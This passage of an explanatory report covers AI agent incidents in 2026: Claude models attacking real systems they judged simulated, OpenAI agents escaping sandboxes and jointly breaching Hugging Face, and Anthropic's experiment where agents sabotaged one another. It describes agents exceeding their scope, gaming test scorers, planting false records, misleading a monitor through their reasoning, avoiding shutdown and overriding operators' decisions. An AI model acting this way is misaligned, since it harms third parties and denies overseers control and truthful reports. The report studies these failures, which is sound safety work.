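This was unintended propagation but not self-replication, because neither the package nor the model copied itself. Unlike a WannaCry infection, one installation did not cause others, so the total could rise only as more systems downloaded the package from PyPI. That limit and the speed of PyPI's defences probably kept the number small. Luck also limited the harm, because an installation on an ordinary company's computer might have done more damage than one on a malware scanner in an isolated environment.

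The package affected any system that ran it, whereas Stuxnet's payload did nothing until it detected its target. One possible explanation is Mythos 5's stated belief, since a maker who thinks nothing exists outside the target has no reason to write a scope limit, however skilled they are.

### Hints of reality and Mythos 5's conduct

If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, better evidence should have changed what it did. To test this, Anthropic resampled from two points early in the run, one where the model was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to the malicious package. Anthropic altered the evidence to make the outside systems look more real or more obviously fake, then let the model continue for five turns.

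The hints changed what the model wrote but hardly changed what it did. At the second point, the model said the target might be real in about 11% of reruns with weaker evidence and 88% with stronger evidence. Whichever kind of evidence it saw, it acted outside the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns at the first point and about 45% at the second.

Only an unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5 from trying to publish the package by its original route. When the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never tried that route, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. So Mythos 5 did distinguish real targets from simulated ones, but the distinction affected its actions only when the evidence that a target was real was nearly conclusive.

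Mythos 5 was able to interpret the evidence better than it did during the incident. Anthropic showed each result from the run in isolation to separate instances of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said this about 1% of the time. It had described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

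The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility most often, about 88% of the time, shortly after it committed to its plan. That rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. When the model conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time.

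This does not prove that the model lied. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and the model's answers varied with the wording of the question. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tools' output described those surroundings as real. But the tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

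### A reminder that wore off

In another resampling experiment, Anthropic inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn of its own since the message, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without the message, it never stopped. The researchers saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model transcripts.

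An instruction to an agent can lose influence as the agent reads and writes more text, and an agent that works for 30 hours writes a lot. A limit in a worm's code doesn't weaken like this. Stuxnet's end date applied as strictly to a copy that had passed through twenty computers as to the first.

The test was harsh because the reminder came after the model had already started on a harmful course of action. Stating the scope at the beginning might have kept it from starting. However, Mythos 5 also usually took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's rebuilt version of the exercise, which stated the scope explicitly from the start but could only be solved by going outside it.

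### Permission and Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 already thought its target was real, so more evidence of that should have made no difference. What mattered was whether it thought it had permission. Anthropic resampled the run with different additions and measured how often the model acted against the real company:

| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login | Total |
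|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Unprompted, the model raised ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked whether it had permission, it answered "yes" 75% of the time, saying that it was taking part in an exercise with a set target. When they then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not.

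On average, the model estimated a chance of about 25% that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. It could have treated this as a reason to check before deleting somebody's account. Its error was partly a mistaken belief and partly a willingness to act on that belief with limited confidence. A clear instruction would probably have prevented the attack, which makes Opus 4.7 the best example of a model that went too far because its operator had not made the limits clear.

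### Whether the research model stopped by luck

The research model rarely repeated its decision to stop, which had looked like the most encouraging event in the July report. Anthropic later reran the model from that point, for up to ten actions each time, and it backed off in 5.5% of the reruns.

This doesn't mean that the model had a 94.5% chance of attacking forever, because it would have had more opportunities to stop. Suppose that each further block of ten actions carries an independent 5.5% chance of stopping. After w blocks:

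chance that the model has stopped = 1 − 0.945^w

If the model's decisions to continue or stop are independent of each other, the chance that it would have stopped is 43% after 100 actions and 94% after 500. It would very probably have stopped eventually, but nobody could have predicted when, and it could have done much more damage first. If the decisions are closely linked, so that a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, the attack could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

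Whether the model stopped still depended on evidence that the company was real. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and always did when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. It seems to have been a matter of chance whether the model drew the right conclusion from the real name, and it then acted on whatever it had concluded.

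When the model first considered whether the internet was real, it wrongly concluded that it was simulated. Separate instances judged 66% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real network, but the model had read only 31% that way. In reruns of the period, it concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. When the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the network was real, it left the real systems alone, but then always looked for a simulated target elsewhere.

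The most effective remedy was to change the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every rerun, it then quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, which suggests that a working exit might have prevented that incident as well. Both models were inclined to stop, at least at first, but the exercise gave them no way to do so.

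### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models then under discussion, had carried on after recognising a real system, while the newest, the research model, had stopped. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but it wanted more testing before concluding that.

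By September Anthropic had identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence selectively to justify their actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that its July report had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts of their beliefs. It still found no attempt by the models to conceal anything, and it had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models.

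The resampling results make the September reading more convincing for Mythos 5, because a model that really believed it was in a simulation should have become more careful as the evidence against this grew. The July reading holds up better for the other models, since a plain prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 and a usable exit stopped the research model. Operators can provide both, which suggests that better instructions could have prevented much of the harm without changing the models, though this would not excuse the models' conduct.

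The apparent trend, however, has largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5, so the difference between their outcomes is weak evidence about the effect of capability. The model that stopped would usually have continued for at least a while. The case that worries Anthropic most involved Mythos 5, a more capable model than Opus 4.7, even though the July report had ranked Opus 4.7's intrusion as having the most serious impact.

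### Why Mythos 5 behaved worse

Anthropic could not find a single cause. One possible cause is that models do much of their training in simulated environments, which may incline them to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were fake. It was right about the surroundings, but this is a bad habit to carry into real systems. The behaviour became less common as training went on, which suggests that training was not steadily rewarding it.

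Anthropic also now regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It trained one version with early forms of some exercises that presented the model with a legitimate obstacle and rewarded it only for accepting failure, and another version without them. Anthropic released the version trained without the exercises, which employees found much more usable and which had only slightly worse safety scores.

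Anthropic has since taken a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and trained it with a wider set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The two shared the first part of their training, so they were probably similar in capability. Propensity can therefore change substantially while capability stays roughly the same, and a developer can make it worse by choosing a model that users find more helpful.

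Biased reasoning can also weaken outside checks. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. After researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Network isolation has an advantage over monitors that can be misled by an agent's reasoning, because that reasoning cannot create a network connection.

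### How the incidents came to light

Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It had found the first three by the next day, among 141,006 runs. By the end of July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's transcripts, outsiders might never have connected these intrusions with an AI model.

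Transcript searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first review, which used an AI agent, overlooked the Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The later search of about 481 million transcripts is evidence against frequent, obvious break-ins, but it relied on Claude to review the transcripts flagged by an initial scan.

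METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees, for an initial eight weeks that the two could extend. METR does not appear to have published a report on them yet. Its list of updates contained none in late November 2026, but the list is incomplete and also omits METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR publications about Anthropic from that autumn are separate from this investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. The account of what the Claude models did, and why, therefore still comes almost entirely from Anthropic,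 though it has released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine.

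## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

Unlike the Claude models, which reached real systems through a connection somebody had left open, the OpenAI agents broke out of an environment OpenAI had built to contain them, found one another, and attacked Hugging Face together.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test made up of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent some software with a known flaw, which it must use to capture the flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that the instructions set a clear scope limit, restricting agents to the specified flaw, and stated that other approaches would fail. The barrier was a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. It failed because the sandboxes shared an internal service for downloading software,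 which agents misused to leave one another messages and reach the internet.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. OpenAI had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it launched, so outsiders can't tell which model was more likely to join in, or whether that training explains the research model's 95% share.

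### An outage, a repair and a recurrence

The trouble began well before July. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the download service.

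A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The run continued until late on 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded the service and caused an outage. While restoring the service, responders found accounts the agents had created for themselves.

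OpenAI treated this as a security flaw to repair. It blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, withdrew a shared password and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. It then resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although its on-call staff had identified the board on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

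The repair lasted only hours. The first new run in Wijk and colleagues' records began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet at 00:06 the next day. By that afternoon, agents were exchanging messages again, using a different method. OpenAI had erased the old messages, but it had trained the research model during the weeks the first board existed. OpenAI's later review found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased over one of the model's training runs, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

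### From a message board to an attack

The most important board appeared late on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 10 July one of the agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. Early the next morning the same agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server. After another agent reproduced this and shared it, hundreds abandoned other projects to join the attack. By the afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers.

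About 700 agents took part in the attack, or 58% of those that used the board. Some agents had probably stopped running before it began, so the share of running agents that joined was probably higher. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined.

OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. The agents had also broken into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. All of this was outside the intended scope.

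Around 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then its agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained administrator control of a cluster of computers on 19 July. An alert that day led OpenAI to the agents, and on 20 July it linked them to the Hugging Face attack.

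### What the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

Most transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them and checked what they could by hand. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators admitted that it might have lied to them without their noticing, which Platformer highlighted. They saw no specific case of this but caught several ordinary mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart.

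The investigators also estimate that they had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, because many transcripts were missing short stretches or ended early. Some agents also communicated in other places, and the copy of the main board did not include those messages. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records that agents had planted while learning to disguise their actions. All the false records the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better-disguised ones would have been harder to find.

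OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their formal period started on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI excluded the message boards used during training, the later attack on its own systems and the quality of its safeguards. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had closed off access to it, so they could not repeat parts of the incident under changed conditions the way Anthropic did with Claude.

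OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed details of the agents' budgets and of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But the missing training details matter for explaining why this model behaved as it did.

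### A cheat that the agents already had

The agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for clues about how ExploitGym's scorer worked. They didn't need to steal the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they didn't trust this cheat. They had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they wanted to learn how it worked, hoping to make a cheat look like an honest solution.

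OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. OpenAI says the agents attacked another company "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Wijk and colleagues examined the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 also wanted task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. An AI model sorted the reasons and the investigators had no time to check the sorting closely, so the exact split is uncertain. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but the two accounts overlap because a record of another agent's attempt could reveal either a solution or how the scorer worked.

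Impossible tasks did much to start the search. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If agents discussed D tasks in all, then:

share of unsolved tasks discussed ÷ share of other tasks discussed = (0.93D/198) ÷ (0.07D/700) ≈ 47

A task that every earlier model had failed was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. Agents with an impossible task and days to work on it kept looking for other ways to complete it, instead of finishing and stopping as they could with a solvable one.

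### Objections that rarely stopped an agent

The agents generally knew they had left their task. In scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues often found agents describing the conduct as unintended, though the researchers give no overall rate. They saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had assumed the company it attacked was part of the exercise.

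Recognising the boundary rarely changed what an agent did. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused, and others refused only particular actions, such as deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

The investigators searched all the agents' transcripts and found that between three and six agents, fewer than one in 200, considered alerting a human, and that none did so. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job, or that they couldn't reach anyone, though they hadn't looked for a way. The investigators were searching for agents reporting misconduct, so the results don't show how often agents thought of asking for permission.

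Some agents asked each other for permission. One wanted to email a dataset's owner and proposed this on the board, where another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person). The first agent obeyed, although both were using a system that agents had broken into. OpenAI describes another case in which an agent paused because its next step would do unauthorised harm. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued.

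### Contagion or a shared habit

Neither investigation describes an agent copying itself. OpenAI had launched every agent, but behavior spread between them through shared methods, assignments and the knowledge that others were already taking part. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Agents also adopted the group's aims at the expense of their own, and some sacrificed their own chances of succeeding at a task to run an experiment that might help the others.

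But agents can behave alike without influencing one another. Nearly all of these ran on the same model and many faced the same problem, so they were likely to have the same ideas. Two seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart. At least three had falsified the record of a command before another agent published the method that became popular.

The agents on the board were also an unusual group. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, at most 6% used the board. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Such agents may have needed little persuasion. Anderson still thinks the group made its members behave worse, and how quickly hundreds switched to the attack after one success supports this. The incident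 alone can't show how many would have done something similar on their own.

### Vaid's experiments

Vaid could separate influence from shared habit by controlling what each agent saw. The 17 preregistered experiments covered 20,111 agents. Agents running the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated on the faulty test 7% of the time when they worked alone and 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In the networks, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest.

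The table gives results for the same model from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, then a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
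| A cheat with no label, then the same warning in the team chat | 20% |

Vaid suggests that acceptance may work as permission, or that the example may simply show an agent how to pass. There is evidence for both. Some agents worked alone, with no cheat to copy, but read a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of these 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without the sentence. But a third of agents copied a cheat after a reviewer had rejected it, which is hard to explain as permission.

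Warnings worked much better when they came early. When the cheat had no label, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, most agents ignored a warning. On the Hugging Face board, news of a successful break-in spread quickly and there were few objections. Judging by Vaid's results, that is about the worst combination.

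Within a single conversation, earlier exposure to an accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating on the next problem from 32% to 70%. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. The message board was not interrupted in this way, because it kept everything its users had posted after their runs ended.

Breaking into a company is much more serious than cheating on a faulty test, and Vaid's results cannot show that agents would copy a break-in as readily. Models also differ in how often they copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

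Something similar has happened outside a controlled experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one of a group of agents working on mathematical proofs found a loophole in the automated checker. As at OpenAI, the cheating spread through a shared store of agents' work. The system added every accepted proof to a library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The group went on to "solve" all 34 remaining problems.

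### Cotra's warning and the case for better isolation

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion than their joint report. In a personal essay quoted by Platformer, she wrote that the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, she said it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

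Her argument is about the rate of change. Six months earlier, in a typical case of cheating, one agent altered a test or opened a file of answers. This time, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one agent's run, and tried to falsify their records. She thinks that after another jump like that, agents might try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which newer models could join and protect. She expects agents to be capable of setting one up within about six months. She has since explained that she meant only this first step, not a takeover in that time, as some readers had thought.

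The joint findings support Cotra on scale and cooperation, but much less on motive. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they tried to deceive people. Cotra replies that agents with these skills could have hidden from humans if they had tried. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what a different group of agents might do. Anderson agrees that this group kept to an unambitious goal, but expects future groups to form around bigger goals, because agents with bigger goals need more help. OpenAI also calls the incident a warning shot, but its technical report describes an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents.

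Other readers made the simpler objection that OpenAI could have run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to one another. This would very probably have prevented the attack, because the agents would have had no shared service to use as a message board and no way to reach Hugging Face. OpenAI's first response was similar: it blocked outgoing connections from the test environment and then removed the download service.

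But OpenAI believed that it had isolated the agents. It says it had tested the sandbox, and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. A barrier that would have held a weaker model did not hold these, so "better isolation" has to mean either barriers that get stronger as the models do or no connection at all. Complete disconnection is practical for a test like ExploitGym, but much less so for agents that a company uses in its everyday research, which are the ones that worry Cotra most.

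OpenAI describes two other protections that it had not applied to these tests. It says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, using the instructions and software from its public products made the model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. Both figures are OpenAI's own, and the second suggests that much of the danger came from how OpenAI ran the model.

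Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for judging the risk only once, at the start of the test. He thinks that each time an agent gains a new ability during a long task, the company should reconsider whether the task should continue (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). OpenAI could have done that after the alert of 27 June, 11 days before agents rebuilt the message board.

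## Agents that wrote self-replicating code against one another

The OpenAI agents' behaviour apparently spread without any self-replicating code, but agents did write such code in an experiment that Anthropic published on 13 August 2026. These agents' assignment was to convert a program from one programming language to another. Nobody had asked for replication or any attack, whereas Robert Morris and the makers of Stuxnet had wanted their programs to replicate.

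### Three orders for one program

In each run, Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to convert the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, but each had a different target language. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* lists the target languages as Rust, Go and TypeScript. Nobody told the agents about one another. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

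The agents were meant to work only on the program and its conversion. Nothing protected one agent's work from the others, since they could disable one another's accounts. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had full administrator rights on the server and could cut off the other two. Ordinary permissions confining each agent to its own workspace would have prevented most of what followed, though they would not have resolved the contradiction in the orders.

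### From interference to sabotage

Each agent was following an instruction as legitimate as the others', but all the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They responded by locking one another out, writing programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and planting malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent. Anthropic describes the sabotage as increasingly aggressive and says it included self-replicating malware.

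At least some of the agents recognized that locking the others out might be wrong. A copy of Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, called it "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless conflict that would make the system unusable. Many runs ended with one agent locking out the rest.

"Self-replicating" may suggest more than Anthropic has shown. Its examples seem to involve code on the server that all three agents were already using, and none shows the code copying itself to another computer, as a worm does. Anthropic also doesn't say how many runs produced self-replicating code or how many copies there were. The experiment is good evidence that agents will sometimes write such code without being asked, but much weaker evidence that they would release a worm.

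### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by their final outcome:

- **Force:** one agent took away the others' access.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, either by standing down or in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the agents reached none of these outcomes within four hours.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 94% to 99.5%, so the result is solid for this setup. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, with dozens still unresolved at the end. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

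The agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, they left apologies alongside the shared code, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had itself behaved badly.

### A better ending after the same beginning

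These results support the view that greater capability improves containment, if containment is measured by how a conflict ends. The more capable models settled more often and sooner, and they often cleaned up after themselves once they reached a truce. Anthropic thinks the difference depends partly on whether a model considers what other agents want and how they will react. It blames the worst behaviour in the experiment on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failing to do this.

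Another of Anthropic's tests fits that explanation. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that, when combined with the others', favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, whichever model was used, so the weaker groups lacked the ability to use what their members knew.

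Capability seems to have made little difference to whether agents went beyond their assignment, since every model began to sabotage the others. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often succeeded in locking out their rivals before they made peace. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action sooner. It regards cooperativeness as largely separate from other capabilities.

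The 98% figure leaves out some of this, because Anthropic classified each run by how it ended. If a Mythos 5 agent seized control of the server and later restored the others' access, the run counted as a truce. Anthropic writes in the main text that this happened "often" with the Mythos models, but in a chart caption that it happened in "some runs".

Whether the more capable models did less harm overall depends on what they did before the truce. Roughly:

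harm done = harm per hour × hours until the conflict ends

A run without a truce lasted four hours, and most runs with the newer models reached a truce in under two. In those runs, a newer model would have to do harm more than twice as fast to do more in total than a model that never reached a truce. Anthropic did not publish harm per hour, so it is unclear which models did more. An early truce would matter even more if the code were multiplying. At the rate WannaCry's infections were doubling before its kill switch took effect, a program would multiply about tenfold in four hours but only about threefold in two.

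Unlike Morris, the agents could also undo much of what they had done, because the code was on machines they could still reach. Anthropic reports no spread beyond its four virtual machines, so the experiment doesn't show whether a truce would have helped if the code had spread further.

### Truces that replaced the operator's decision

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament. Each agent wrote the program in its own language, and they agreed that the best-performing version would win. In the example Anthropic gives, the Rust agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents graciously gave up their assignments.

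Holding a contest was much better than sabotage. The three orders contradicted each other, so at least two would have gone unfulfilled anyway. But the choice of language belonged to the people who had given the orders, and the agents made it for them, using a contest that one agent had tried to bias. Other agents stopped and asked for a human, which left the choice to those people. Anthropic counts both outcomes as truces, so a model could reach a truce every time and still exceed its authority in some of those runs.

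Anthropic sees a wider tradeoff here. Developers want agents that can make important decisions without supervision but that also stop and defer to a human when instructions are ambiguous.

### A conflict that nobody designed

The contradictory orders are the most obvious reason to doubt that the experiment is good evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic says something it saw in real deployment inspired the test, but does not identify the case. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a June 2026 report on the model's testing, describes a likely candidate.

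While Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, a fault in the software that ran them sometimes started several in the same workspace. These agents had to share files and a limit on how often they could call an outside service. Many shut down the others in their workspace and took steps to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly assumed that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them, and tried to avoid triggering it.

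Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare and had seen only this one in the internal traffic it monitored. Still, accidentally sharing a workspace was enough to start it. The agents had separate problems to solve, and nobody had given them contradictory orders. The system card mentions no truce, although the same model nearly always reached one in the later experiment. The difference may be that agents working on a shared program can see from the changes what the others are trying to do, while an agent that blames a safety filter for its troubles has no reason to look for another agent to negotiate with.

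Agents can also overwhelm a shared system without hostility. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested access up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. As with the Morris worm, the damage came from many copies doing the same thing at once.

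Anthropic attributes such failures partly to agents on the same model behaving alike. When it asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 independently gave their first piece of work the same name. So three copies of one model are likely to share the same suspicions, but they may also compromise more easily. The conflict experiment never mixed models, so it can't show which effect matters more.

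### Other developers' models and other tasks

All the models in the conflict experiment came from Anthropic, and all did the same kind of work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks, such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. The reported problems were milder than malware and varied a lot between models. Some agents stalled as the team grew, and some overrode other users' requests.

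Naming a team leader and clearly stating priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with group orders. Neither change to the setup required a more capable model. In the conflict experiment, an equivalent change would have been to tell each agent that the other two existed and who had the final say.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also suggests that the setup matters, though its agents played a war game and could not attack computers. Across 320 games with four models, 65% of ordinary games ended in war. The share fell to 42.5% when the agents could communicate and rose to 81.3% when there were more of them. When the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. If the same holds for agents on a server, a conflict among 30 could be harder to settle than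 one among three. GPT-5 had the highest rate of war, at 96.3% of its games, while the smaller GPT-5 Mini benefited most from communication. This doesn't fit a simple rule that more capable models are more peaceful, but each model played only 20 games of each type.

Newer models were also trained differently from older ones, so Anthropic's results can't isolate the effect of capability. According to Anderson, after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to lie, form cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in a simulated business competition. Anthropic blamed this training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it trained Opus 4.8 without either. A similar change in training could explain some of the difference between Opus 4.6 and the models that settled more often.

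Anderson thinks more aggressive training could make agents so eager to finish their tasks that small mistakes set off conflicts, even where everyone is supposed to be cooperating. But training agents to cooperate more is also risky, because an agent that readily gives up its own task, though less likely to start a fight over a server, is more likely to join a group that is doing something worse. OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another during the Hugging Face attack partly because it had trained them to work under the direction of other agents.

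Anderson notes that the evaluations developers publish with new models hardly measure how groups of agents tend to behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published less than three weeks after the conflict experiment, lists its multi-agent tests under capabilities, and its alignment assessment has no section on conflicts between agents. Anthropic has rerun the Mythos 5 package incident with newer models, but that scenario involves an agent working alone.

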